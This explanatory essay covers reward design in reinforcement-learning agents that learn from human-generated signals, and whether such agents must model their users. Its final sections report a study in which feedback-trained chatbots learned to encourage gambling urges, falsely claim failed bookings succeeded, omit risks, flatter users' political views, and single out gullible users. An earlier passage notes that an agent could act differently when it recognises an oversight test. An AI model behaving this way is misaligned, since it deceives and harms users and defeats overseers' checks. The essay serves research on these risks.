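# Rewards from human-generated signals in agents that learn from experience

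## What do the proposals say about where rewards come from?

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. In the field's best-known successes, a game or simulator supplied the reward, such as a win at Go or points in a video game. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that future agents learn mainly from their own interactions with the real world, with rewards taken from measurable quantities such as heart rate, exam results, sales and users' satisfaction. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

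Many of the quantities the proposals name depend on people. Heart rate comes from a user's body, and a sale depends on a customer's decision. This raises the questions of whether an agent that maximises such numbers has to model the people behind them, and what happens to the numbers when a capable agent optimises them.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

One example of an agent that learns from experience is a health assistant that runs on a user's phone and watch. At each step, the agent receives an observation (last night's sleep, a message from the user), chooses an action (suggest a walk, say nothing) and receives a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that computes that number from what happened. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

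Since a walk today may pay off only in a month, the agent also needs some way to count future reward. The textbook way is to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum,

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards fade. This determines the agent's horizon, meaning how far into the future it counts reward when it chooses an action. With one step a day and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward thirty days further off gets about 4% of the weight of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it gets 74%. A fitness plan that is unpleasant for a month before it helps is worthless to an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and may be the best plan available at $\gamma = 0.99$.

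Silver and Sutton want agents with long horizons. Their health assistant follows a user for many months and their language tutor for months or years, and either may take steps that do short-term harm for a later gain. Researchers disagree about how best to add up rewards over such long periods. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) list the expected sum of rewards among four foundations of reinforcement learning that they consider antithetical to the goals of continual learning.

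An agent can learn its policy with or without a world model. A model-free agent learns which actions led to reward in which situations, and repeats them. If users' heart rates fell after a model-free health assistant suggested walks, it would suggest more walks without needing to represent why they fell. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, so it can compare several actions before taking one. Silver and Sutton favour world models. In their example, a health assistant considers recommending a local gym or a health podcast, and uses its model to predict how the user's heart rate or sleep would change and what the user would say next.

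### Prejudged and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton begin with how developers of language models already get rewards. An expert judges whether the model's action was good, or picks the best of several answers. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the expert rates the action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, a doctor might approve of the model's medical advice without anyone checking whether the patient got better.

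They object that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent. If an exercise programme would work very well but looks wrong to the expert, the expert gives it a low score and training steers the agent away from it. The argument is sound, but the ceiling is higher than the expert's own skill, because people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. Training on their ratings can improve the agent until they can no longer tell which of two strategies is better.

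A grounded reward measures the results of an agent's actions. For the health assistant, Silver and Sutton suggest a combination of resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. They also suggest exam results for a language tutor, measured carbon dioxide levels for an agent trying to reduce global warming, and simulated tensile strength for an agent looking for a stronger material.

Reinforcement learning agents traditionally learn a value function, a running estimate of future reward. Silver and Sutton observe later in their paper that training on human ratings avoided the need for one by using human experts in place of the machine's estimates. An expert's score and a value function are both predictions made before the consequences are known, but the agent revises only its value function when the reward turns out higher or lower than predicted.

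Silver and Sutton also write that grounded rewards "may arise from humans that are part of the agent's environment". A user could report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise or how much a headache hurt, and the assistant could use the reports to improve its recipes, its fitness advice or the medication it recommends. They expect these reports to lead to better help than having an expert judge the recipe or treatment in advance. In a footnote, they add that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are a large part of what it experiences.

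They then list 23 quantities that could serve as rewards. Some, such as distance, speed, energy consumption and climate metrics, have little to do with anyone's mind or body. About half depend directly on people, among them hunger, productivity, health metrics, profit, sales, exam results, visits, likes, income, and pleasure or pain. Shortly afterwards they refer to "grounded, non-human reward signals", which seems inconsistent with a list that includes hunger and likes. The most charitable reading is that "non-human" means free of human prejudgement.

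Whether a reward comes from a person is separate from whether it is grounded or prejudged. A headache report is human and grounded, while an expert's score for a treatment plan is human and prejudged. A simulator's figure for tensile strength involves no person and is grounded in the simulator. An automatic grader that scores treatment plans on sight also involves no person, but its scores are prejudged. An agent can therefore move from prejudged to grounded rewards and still rely on people. In health, teaching and commerce, the move mostly changes what people contribute, from an opinion to a pulse, a purchase or a complaint.

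Silver and Sutton's evidence comes almost entirely from tasks where people play no part in the reward. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proof checker accepts or rejects each proof regardless of how persuasive it might seem to a person. The other successes they cite are mostly in board games, video games, robot dexterity and data-centre cooling. The fitness assistant and the Spanish tutor are illustrations of what might work. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents did not get from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards".

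The paper proposes bridging this gap with a reward function that the user can adjust. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward, so it can select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. Users also give feedback, such as how satisfied they are, which is used to retrain the network. The paper calls this bi-level optimisation because the search for better behaviour runs inside a search for a better reward function.

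If the user's goal is "improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the goal is "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. Silver and Sutton need the adjustable function because they think a single signal is not enough for a general assistant. An agent that maximises one fixed signal would not reliably do what its user asks, even if it became broadly intelligent. Silver and Sutton mention an argument that maximising one signal well enough in a rich environment could produce such intelligence, since reaching even a simple goal may take many skills.

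A person or a network still has to set the weight of an hour of sleep relative to a thousand steps. Each of these signals is also only a measurable proxy for what the user cares about. People don't usually take up exercise to raise their step count, for example. A proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

### How people enter the signals

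A human-generated signal is a measurable quantity that depends on a person's body, behaviour, report or judgement. The paper's examples differ considerably in how the person links the agent's action to the measured quantity.

| Where the person comes in | Examples | What must change for the number to change |
|---|---|---|
| Body measurement | Resting heart rate, sleep duration | The user's physiology |
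| Behaviour | Steps taken, sales, visits | What people do |
| Test performance | Spanish exam results | The student's answers, or the marks an examiner gives them |
| Report of experience | Taste of a cake, fatigue, headache pain | What the user feels, or what the user says about it |
| Rating of the agent | Likes | The user's opinion of what the agent produced |
| Feedback on the reward function | Satisfaction during learning | Which signals earn reward from then on |

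Resting heart rate depends on the user's decisions as well as their body, though it looks like the least personal entry because the user need not hold any opinion or even notice the measurement. The health assistant cannot exercise on the user's behalf. It sends a message, the user reads it and decides whether to go for a run, and some weeks of running lower the heart rate. An insulin pump that adjusted its own dose would not need the user to decide, but the assistants in Silver and Sutton's examples act mainly by advising.

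When rewards come from steps or purchases, the agent is rewarded for a person's decision itself. A sale records that a customer bought something, but not whether they needed it or later regretted it. Profit, income and economic indicators combine many people's decisions, so they depend less on any one person's reaction and more on the average reaction.

An exam mark depends on the student and on a second person, the examiner, who often has some discretion. The examiner judges the student's Spanish and usually knows nothing about the tutor's lessons, so the mark is a consequence of the teaching, not a prejudgement of it.

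Unlike body measurements, reports of experience require the user to put their state into words or a number. No measure of pain is better than the user's report, because only the user feels it. But the reward can then change either because the pain changes or because the user describes it differently. Ratings differ further from body measurements because they judge the agent's own output. An agent has to relieve pain to honestly earn a better pain report, but it can earn a like if the user simply thinks well of what it did.

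Feedback that adjusts the reward function affects rewards for the longest time. A low heart rate this morning raises only this morning's reward, while a complaint that the assistant nags too much may change what counts as success for as long as the new reward function is in use.

### Where the line between grounded and prejudged blurs

Suppose the assistant recommends a headache remedy and the user taps a thumbs-up before taking it. The tap records that the advice sounded sensible, so as a measure of pain relief it is prejudgement, even though it came from the patient and not a doctor. If the user instead takes the remedy and waits until the evening to tap, the tap can depend on what happened to the headache, which makes it grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense.

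But if the goal was to reassure a worried user, the immediate tap is grounded, because the reassurance has already happened and the tap measures it. Similarly, a listener who laughs straight away at a joke is not predicting anything. So whether a signal is grounded or prejudged depends on the goal, and timing is only a rough guide. A better test is whether the consequence that matters has occurred by the time of the measurement, and whether a different consequence would have changed the result.

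By that test, the evening tap is only partly grounded. Many headaches pass on their own, and some users will tap thumbs-up for a pleasant assistant whether or not the pain went away. Spontaneous recoveries do little damage to learning, because over many headaches they average out across good and bad advice. The effect of manner does not average out, because the agent's own actions determine its manner. If a warmer tone brings more thumbs-up, the agent gets reward for the tone and learns to use it.

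Other entries on Silver and Sutton's list are mixed in the same way. One is stock prices, which consist largely of investors' forecasts. If a company's shares jump the afternoon it announces a plan, the jump is a real event in the agent's environment, but it also reflects thousands of people's prejudgments of the plan. A Spanish exam result is grounded for a student whose goal is to pass, but it is only a prediction for one who wants to talk to relatives in Seville next summer. A cake's taste is known within minutes, while its effect on the eater's weight takes much longer to appear.

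The design of the adjustable reward function creates a version of this problem. The network receives the conversation with the user as well as the readings from the watch. Cheerful messages probably correlate with later satisfaction, so a network tuned to predict satisfaction may learn to score the conversation. It would then give reward before the user's heart rate had time to change, which would again be prejudgement, made by a network instead of a human expert. Silver and Sutton only sketch the design and do not specify how much weight measured outcomes must have. Their distinction between grounded and prejudged rewards is still useful, because an evening report of pain gives the agent more information about pain than a doctor's guess in the morning. But groundedness is a matter of degree, and calling a reward grounded does not settle what the agent will learn from it.

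### Silver's and Sutton's companies in 2026

The proposal appeared in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. Its two authors have since set up separate companies, and they disagree about where an agent should get its experience.

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and four of the six cofounders it had added by September were Silver's former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). Its mission, as published on the *Ineffable Intelligence* page of its investor EQT, is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, "without relying on human data". *Partnering with Ineffable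 Intelligence*, by another investor, Sequoia Capital, says the agent will learn without pre-training or imitation, "in a world built to teach it".

That world is simulated, at least to begin with. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview with WIRED, Silver described putting agents inside simulations where they would learn to achieve goals and to collaborate, but he declined to say what the simulations look like. The 2025 paper had treated simulation as an earlier era, whose agents never made it into the open world. The change matters a great deal for rewards because a simulation has no real users who can report a headache. Its builders can write the reward in directly, like a game score, or they can program artificial people whose reports and purchases supply it, in which case how human the signal is depends on the program. EQT's statement of the mission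 does not specify a reward.

Sutton left the start-up Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab's stated goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. In November, Javed announced a first funding round, co-led by Sequoia, which had also co-led Ineffable's. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026) gives no amount because the investors have not disclosed one.

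In an interview on Sequoia's podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders base their approach on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason, and his example is other people. What mattered to him during the conversation was what his interviewers were thinking, and "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". He had made a related argument in a lecture at MIT in May, using the difficulty of modelling other people to explain why an agent must keep learning after deployment (The Tech, 2026).

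One of the interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, and that it works. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them each time the real world turned out differently, and asked why the agent shouldn't make the fixes itself. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". The driving example is better evidence against Sutton than Javed allows, because a simulator good enough to train a car has to reproduce some of the behaviour of other people on the road. But it only has to reproduce what they do in traffic, which is far less than a health assistant or a tutor would need to know about its user.

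NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* summarises Sutton's published design for such an agent. The design is model-based, and every part of it learns continually. The agent constructs features of its experience, uses them to set itself subtasks, learns to carry those out, models the results and plans with those models. It would thus create many of its own intermediate goals, but the reward it ultimately pursues still has to come from elsewhere, which for an assistant means from its user. Sutton says in the podcast that an intelligent assistant has to get better over time and "has to know what you want".

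Javed would also like each user to have a separate learner. He cites Tab, the code-completion feature of the programming tool Cursor, as an existing product whose weights change with use. As he understands it, the company pools data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. He would rather teach his own copy of a model something specific than "fight with 100,000 other people" over what a shared one learns. In a pooled system, any one person's habits barely affect the weights. If the agent learns from a single user, that user's signals can be its entire reward, and whatever it learns about raising them is knowledge about that person. That knowledge would never be complete. Javed points out that two equally complex systems cannot model each other, and the founders expect any agent to use approximations that it corrects as it goes.

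## Does maximising a human-generated signal require a model of the people behind it?

An agent that raises a user's step count has learned something about that user, even if only that reminders work better at six o'clock than at eight. Whether this counts as a model of a person depends partly on how "model" is defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators, simulators and even action policies, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports prediction or decisions. By that definition, nearly every agent that succeeds with people has a model of them, but these models differ in how much they contain, and how much an agent needs depends on its job.

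### Four levels of person model

| Level | What it covers | Example in a health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average responses | The usual result of each action | A 6 p.m. reminder brings 900 steps on average |
| 2. Personal predictions | What this person will do next, given their history | After two bad nights, this user ignores evening reminders |
| 3. Psychological model | The person's beliefs, wants and weaknesses | The user thinks running ruins knees, wants to look fit for a wedding and gives in to guilt |
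| 4. Overseer model | How the person rates and corrects the agent | The user mutes the app after three reminders in a day and gives low ratings when tired |

A psychological model lets the agent predict reactions to actions it has never tried. If the assistant represents the user's worry about their knees, it can expect the user to prefer a swimming plan to a running plan before it has suggested either. Predictions about the user based only on past reminders would not help it make that comparison.

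An overseer model gets a separate level because of its subject more than its depth. It describes a person whose ratings and corrections can determine the agent's later rewards and whether the agent keeps running. The model can be as shallow as the statistic that users who get more than three reminders a day leave bad reviews, or it can include what the user believes about the agent and which of the agent's actions the user never sees.

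### A reminder agent that needs only averages

Take an agent with one decision a day: whether to send an exercise reminder at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. or 6 p.m. Its reward is the number of steps the user takes in the next two hours. The agent keeps an average $Q(h)$ for each hour $h$ and updates it after each reminder:

$$Q(h) \leftarrow Q(h) + \frac{r - Q(h)}{N(h)}$$

Here $r$ is the latest step count and $N(h)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that hour. The agent usually picks the hour with the highest average and occasionally tries another. Suppose the averages settle at 300, 450 and 900 steps. The agent then sends nearly all its reminders at six, and as long as the user's routine holds, no other fixed hour would yield more reward. Its only model of the user is these three averages, which don't represent the fact that the user leaves work at half past five.

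If the user then asks for better sleep instead, the agent has to spend weeks collecting new averages, because step averages contain no information about sleep and evening exercise might harm it. An agent that had also learned how bedtime and sleep changed after each reminder could choose a new hour for the reminder the same day.

A changed routine causes a different problem. If the user moves to night shifts after 200 evening reminders, the next reminder moves the 6 p.m. average only about half a percent of the way toward the new count. An agent that gives recent days more weight will recover sooner, and one that makes personal predictions from the user's waking time may recover within days. To choose well on the first night shift, though, the agent would need the causal knowledge that the reminder used to work because the user had just finished work, not because it was 6 p.m. Richens and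 Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that stays close to the best possible performance across a large enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

An agent that plans over months must also track things that build up slowly. Daily nagging might add 200 steps a day for three weeks and then lead the user to mute the app. To avoid that, the agent needs some estimate of the user's remaining patience and enough of an overseer model to predict the muting. The estimate could be part of a psychological model, but a count of reminders ignored in the past fortnight might predict muting just as well. With a psychological model, the agent can use one estimate of patience for reminders, diet tips and questions about sleep, instead of learning a separate count for each. That is a reason to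 expect capable agents to develop one, but it doesn't show that they must.

### The argument that capable agents must model people

The general argument is that an agent competent at many long-term goals must hold information that predicts how its environment responds to its actions. When the reward is a human-generated signal, that environment includes people, whose responses affect the signal. The agent must therefore hold information that predicts people's responses.

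Versions of the first premise go back at least to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less. Under its assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, but it might also respond to every state in the same way, so it need not be a good model of the system.

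Their own theorem supports the premise much better. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe, and at least two actions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions must not change over time. Let $p$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A world model is a set of estimates $\hat{p}$, one for each transition, with bounded error.

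The agent takes a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. For $n$ greater than 1, the policy of any such agent determines estimates that satisfy

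$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a user goes for a walk after 30% of reminders, and the agent's failure rate is 10%. The estimate of the user's response rate can be off by at most about 0.10 at depth 50, and by about 0.03 at depth 500. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on deep enough goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a hard workout injures the user one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence and have almost no information about the risk of injury.

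The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Let the state be "user at home at 6 p.m.", the action "send a reminder" and the outcome "user goes for a walk". An investigator gives the agent the goal of getting either at most $r$ walks or more than $r$ walks from the next 20 reminders in this situation. The agent's first action commits it to one of these results. After that it can only keep returning to the situation and sending reminders, so a competent agent commits to the more likely one.

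With $r = 0$, "more than $r$" is nearly certain. As the investigator raises $r$, the agent eventually switches to "at most $r$", at the median number of walks. For a user who walks 30% of the time, the chance of at most five walks in 20 is 42% and the chance of at most six is 61%, so a perfect agent switches at six, which gives the correct estimate of 6/20, or 30%. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the bound depends on $\delta$. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the investigator can recover the whole model without looking inside the agent.

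A user might tell an assistant, "Get me out walking ten times this month, or book me a class if that won't happen." This has much the same form as asking for at most six walks in 20 reminders, which no user would do. To handle requests like the first one well, the assistant needs a decent idea of how often the user will walk.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so no useful bound on the failure rate held for all goals. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the goal depth the agent could handle with a low average failure rate.

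By contrast, an agent whose goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action only has to identify which action is most likely to achieve each one. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract even a rough bound on the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal for such goals. The reminder agent is close to this case, because once it had finished learning, it could discard its three averages and keep only their order.

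### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but no assistant sees the full state of a person. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to choose its actions at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent can reach one half by flipping a coin between the two branches of an either-or goal, which reveals nothing. Below that threshold, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cifuentes also showed that an agent that doesn't randomise can be tested with much simpler goals that each offer a choice between two sequences.

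The extension to hidden states covers only goals that refer to the true state of the environment, which the agent may not be able to see. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then acts at random until the required events happen. This is optimal only because delay isn't penalised. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if delay were penalised, and that it does fail when goals refer to what the agent observes.

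Human-generated rewards are observations. If the reward is a pain score, the agent's goal is defined in terms of the score, so the theorem does not show that the agent must know anything about the pain. An agent rewarded for low scores needs to predict only what the user will report, though it would need to predict pain if it were rewarded for real relief.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a result that fits this situation better. The agent sees only observations and bets on future ones, such as whether the user's watch will record a walk after a reminder. It needs to do well only on average over some set of bets. Two users might look identical at 6 p.m., with the same heart rate in the same place, but one has walked after most recent reminders and has an 80% chance of walking now, while the other has ignored ten in a row and has a 20% chance. An agent that remembers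 their histories can be right 80% of the time, while one that treats them alike will be right half the time on average, which is more than a third lower. Nayebi's theorem gives a general bound, showing that an agent with low average losses cannot have a memory that merges histories which call for opposite confident bets.

By the same reasoning, if a new job or an injury changes which bet is right, the agent's memory has to reflect the change. Together these results come close to proving that a competent assistant needs personal predictions, but the predictions need only be detailed enough to choose the right bets. An agent that faces only simple yes-or-no bets need not distinguish a user with a 60% chance of walking from one with a 90% chance, because the same bet is right for both.

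### One reward or many goals

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that can take on many different goals. An agent with one fixed reward needs only the best action in each situation for that reward, and the same actions can be best for users who react quite differently. A long horizon doesn't change this by itself. A model-free agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ can learn that easing off reminders in the second week leads to more steps by the end of the month, and store that as a high value for easing off, without predicting anything the user does in between. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent that only maximises total steps over a year needs a model of the user.

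The assistant that Silver and Sutton propose fits the theorem better, because users are meant to steer it towards whatever goals they choose. It doesn't have to handle every conceivable goal, since the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only about $n$ either-or goals to estimate each probability. But the theorem assumes the agent can pursue a new goal competently straight away. An assistant that has weeks to relearn after each change of goal can manage with a smaller model, but it will give bad advice during those weeks.

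Realistic agents also don't achieve competence across all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, and its policy is not perfect, then its failure rate will exceed any given limit on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore assumes only that the agent does well on goals that test one particular transition, and shows that its model of that transition must be accurate. The error bound is often tighter than the 2025 one. For the user who walks after 30% of reminders, with the same 10% failure rate at depth 50, it is about 0.04. The agent can still succeed with a completely wrong model of other transitions.

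For an assistant that works by giving advice, the user's response is one of the transitions it must predict correctly. Lu and colleagues describe web tasks in which success depends on a single step, such as logging in. Nearly every plan a health assistant makes has a step like that, where the user reads a message and either gets up or doesn't. The assistant can be mistaken about the weather or the physiology of the heart and still do its job, but its plans will fail if it is mistaken about this step. So these weaker theorems still support the argument for health and teaching, but not for an agent that searches for stronger materials.

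The model of the person may also be narrow. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that agents able to carry out a limited set of intended actions must have a partial world model covering those actions. In their robot experiments, a language model that made predictions only for relevant actions led to higher rewards than one used as a full world model, because it left the robot fewer options to search. Similarly, a sales agent could do well by predicting in detail what customers will buy, without predicting whether they will regret it.

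People also violate the 2025 theorem's assumptions about the environment. Extraction requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly and find the same probabilities each time. But seeing the same reminder 20 times changes a user, and a user who deletes the app may never come back. The theorem therefore doesn't apply literally to any real person. Nayebi's bets avoid part of this difficulty because they concern what happens next after a given history and never require the user to return to an earlier state. However, his conclusion is closer to his assumption, since an agent that bets well on what a user will do has information about that behaviour.

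### When people disappear into a total

Some human-generated signals combine so many people that no individual matters much. Suppose 10,000 customers visit an online shop each day and each independently has a 2% chance of buying something. The shop will make about 200 sales, usually give or take 14, and an agent can predict this without knowing anything about any one customer. If the agent's only action is to set one price for everybody, a demand curve is enough. The curve describes how many people buy at each price, but not how any of them decides.

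An agent that can treat customers differently can increase its reward by modelling them individually. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 2% chance of buying, and a pushy message raises that chance to 4% for half of them and lowers it to zero for the other half. Sending the message to everyone leaves total sales at about 200, so an agent that knows only the averages has no reason to use it. An agent that can tell the two groups apart sends it only to the first half and makes about 300 sales. The reward is total sales in both cases, so an agent can benefit from modelling individual people even when its reward is an aggregate. Whether it does depends more on the range of actions available to it than on the choice of an aggregate signal.

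### Information in a policy and a mental model

Even where both premises hold, the conclusion is only about the information in the policy. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model. It does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or what, if anything, the agent knows in a deeper sense. A huge lookup table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem just as a neural network would.

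The recovered model also contains only the states that the investigator puts into the description. If these are messages, step counts and sleep, the model predicts only those. It contains the user's beliefs and wants only if someone has included them among the states, or to the extent that they leave traces in the user's history that change which action is right. None of the theorems shows that an agent must represent a want as a want. An agent can also predict the user's states without being able to explain them. It can satisfy the 2025 theorem without knowing whether stress causes the user's poor sleep or poor sleep causes the stress, since both can fit the same transition probabilities. It would need to know if something new, such as a sleeping pill, acted on only one of them.

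The case for richer person models rests more on design than on proof. The world model in Silver and Sutton's example explicitly predicts the user's sleep and future dialogue, so it includes a person model by design. Predicting dialogue is especially demanding because what a user will type next week depends on their mood, plans and opinion of the assistant. Silver and Sutton also want the world model to predict reward. Since users' feedback can retrain the reward function, an accurate forecast of reward several months ahead has to account for what users will complain about and how the function will change as a result. This requires at least a rough model of the overseer. The theorems cannot establish whether trained systems actually develop such models, so that has to be tested by experiment.

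### Why person models matter for safety

The best-known case for keeping models of people out of powerful AI is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. They distinguish what people want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving of something that looks good. A model of human approval captures the way people judge, so an agent that optimises against it may learn to win approval without giving people what they want.

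Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about losing independent checks. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and engineers inspect the plan before building it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim at looking good. If it also has an accurate model of the engineers, the plan may look good because the system has learned what they approve of. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers: the score goes up but becomes a less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject. In Silver and Sutton's design, the user's satisfaction is the check on the reward function, so an assistant with a good model of the user would weaken that check.

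Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in a system that understands people could produce one that exploits them. An assistant that can predict which message will get a tired user to leave the house could use the same knowledge to predict which message will get them to buy something. A faulty system that knows only about proteins would have less knowledge it could use to exploit people. They add that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, though this concern applies to far richer models than a step counter needs.

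Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive, and they list several difficulties with avoiding human models. A transit network is for people, so a useful description of the task already includes facts about them, and most tasks are hard to specify properly without some model of what people want. The difficulty is greater with human-generated rewards, since a health assistant with no idea how its user reacts would be useless. Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modelling as a choice to make early, and as something to do very well or avoid altogether, which seems too stark for assistants. The reminder agent's three averages give it almost no means of fooling anyone, while a detailed model of the user's guilt and of what the user checks would give it many. It makes more sense to ask for the lowest level of person model that is enough for the task.

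Another objection is that avoiding human models could mean giving up human oversight. If people correct how an agent reasons as well as what it produces, the agent will learn something about them from their corrections. For an agent that works on physics, this could be most of what it learns about people, so there is a real trade-off between overseeing it and keeping it from modelling people. A sales or health agent already learns about people from its task, so giving up oversight would do little to prevent this. The objection is therefore strongest for agents of this kind, which Silver and Sutton's human-generated rewards would produce.

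Richens and colleagues see an opportunity in what worries Kumar and Garrabrant. If a capable agent's policy must encode a model of its environment, overseers might be able to extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans, including how it expects people to respond. For example, they could find out whether a health assistant expects its user to keep exercising after the reminders stop. So far the method has worked in an environment with 20 states. It infers the model from the agent's competent behaviour on goals the investigator sets. An agent that had learned that its overseers were watching, and recognised those goals as a test, could behave differently during the test and yield a false model.

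## Do trained systems learn to predict their users and tell them apart?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots learned to give harmful replies that some users rewarded, and to tell those users apart from the rest.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

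Williams and colleagues started their main experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model that had already had safety training. They put it in four kinds of conversation, all lasting one or two exchanges.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge, such as to gamble or drink | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
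| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which the booking tool fails to book | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful | The conversation, if they went ahead and it felt good | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

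In each round of training, the current model talked to a batch of simulated users, whose opening situations another language model had written. A rater model, told to take the user's point of view, then scored every reply from 1 to 10. The reward for a reply was the expected score,

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the rater model assigned to score $k$. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. No step in this loop trains the model to predict its user.

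Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the model could discover harmful replies only through random variation in what it wrote, and its earlier safety training made those replies less likely.

In the booking task, users could not see the tool's error message, and those who were told about the error tended to give low ratings. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead raised doubts about the trip or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. Users gave their ratings before they could find out whether they had a seat on the plane, so the ratings depended only on how the model's message sounded to them.

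### When only 2% of users can be gamed

In these first runs every user was "gameable", meaning that the model could get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully. This assumption is reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users non-gameable. They also gave the model notes on each user, much like those a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent.

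When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and to behave properly with the rest. It has the same incentive as the shop agent that sends its pushy message only to customers who respond to it. If encouragement raised a gameable user's rating by four points and lowered anyone else's by four, encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 3.84 points. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise the average by 0.08, a tiny gain, but one that doesn't lower anyone else's rating.

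The word "gullible" makes this task fairly easy, since a language model's training text includes a lot about gullible people. The researchers had the same worry and also ran versions without the label. Those versions used an even mix of the two kinds of user, so they don't show that 2% would have been enough without the label.

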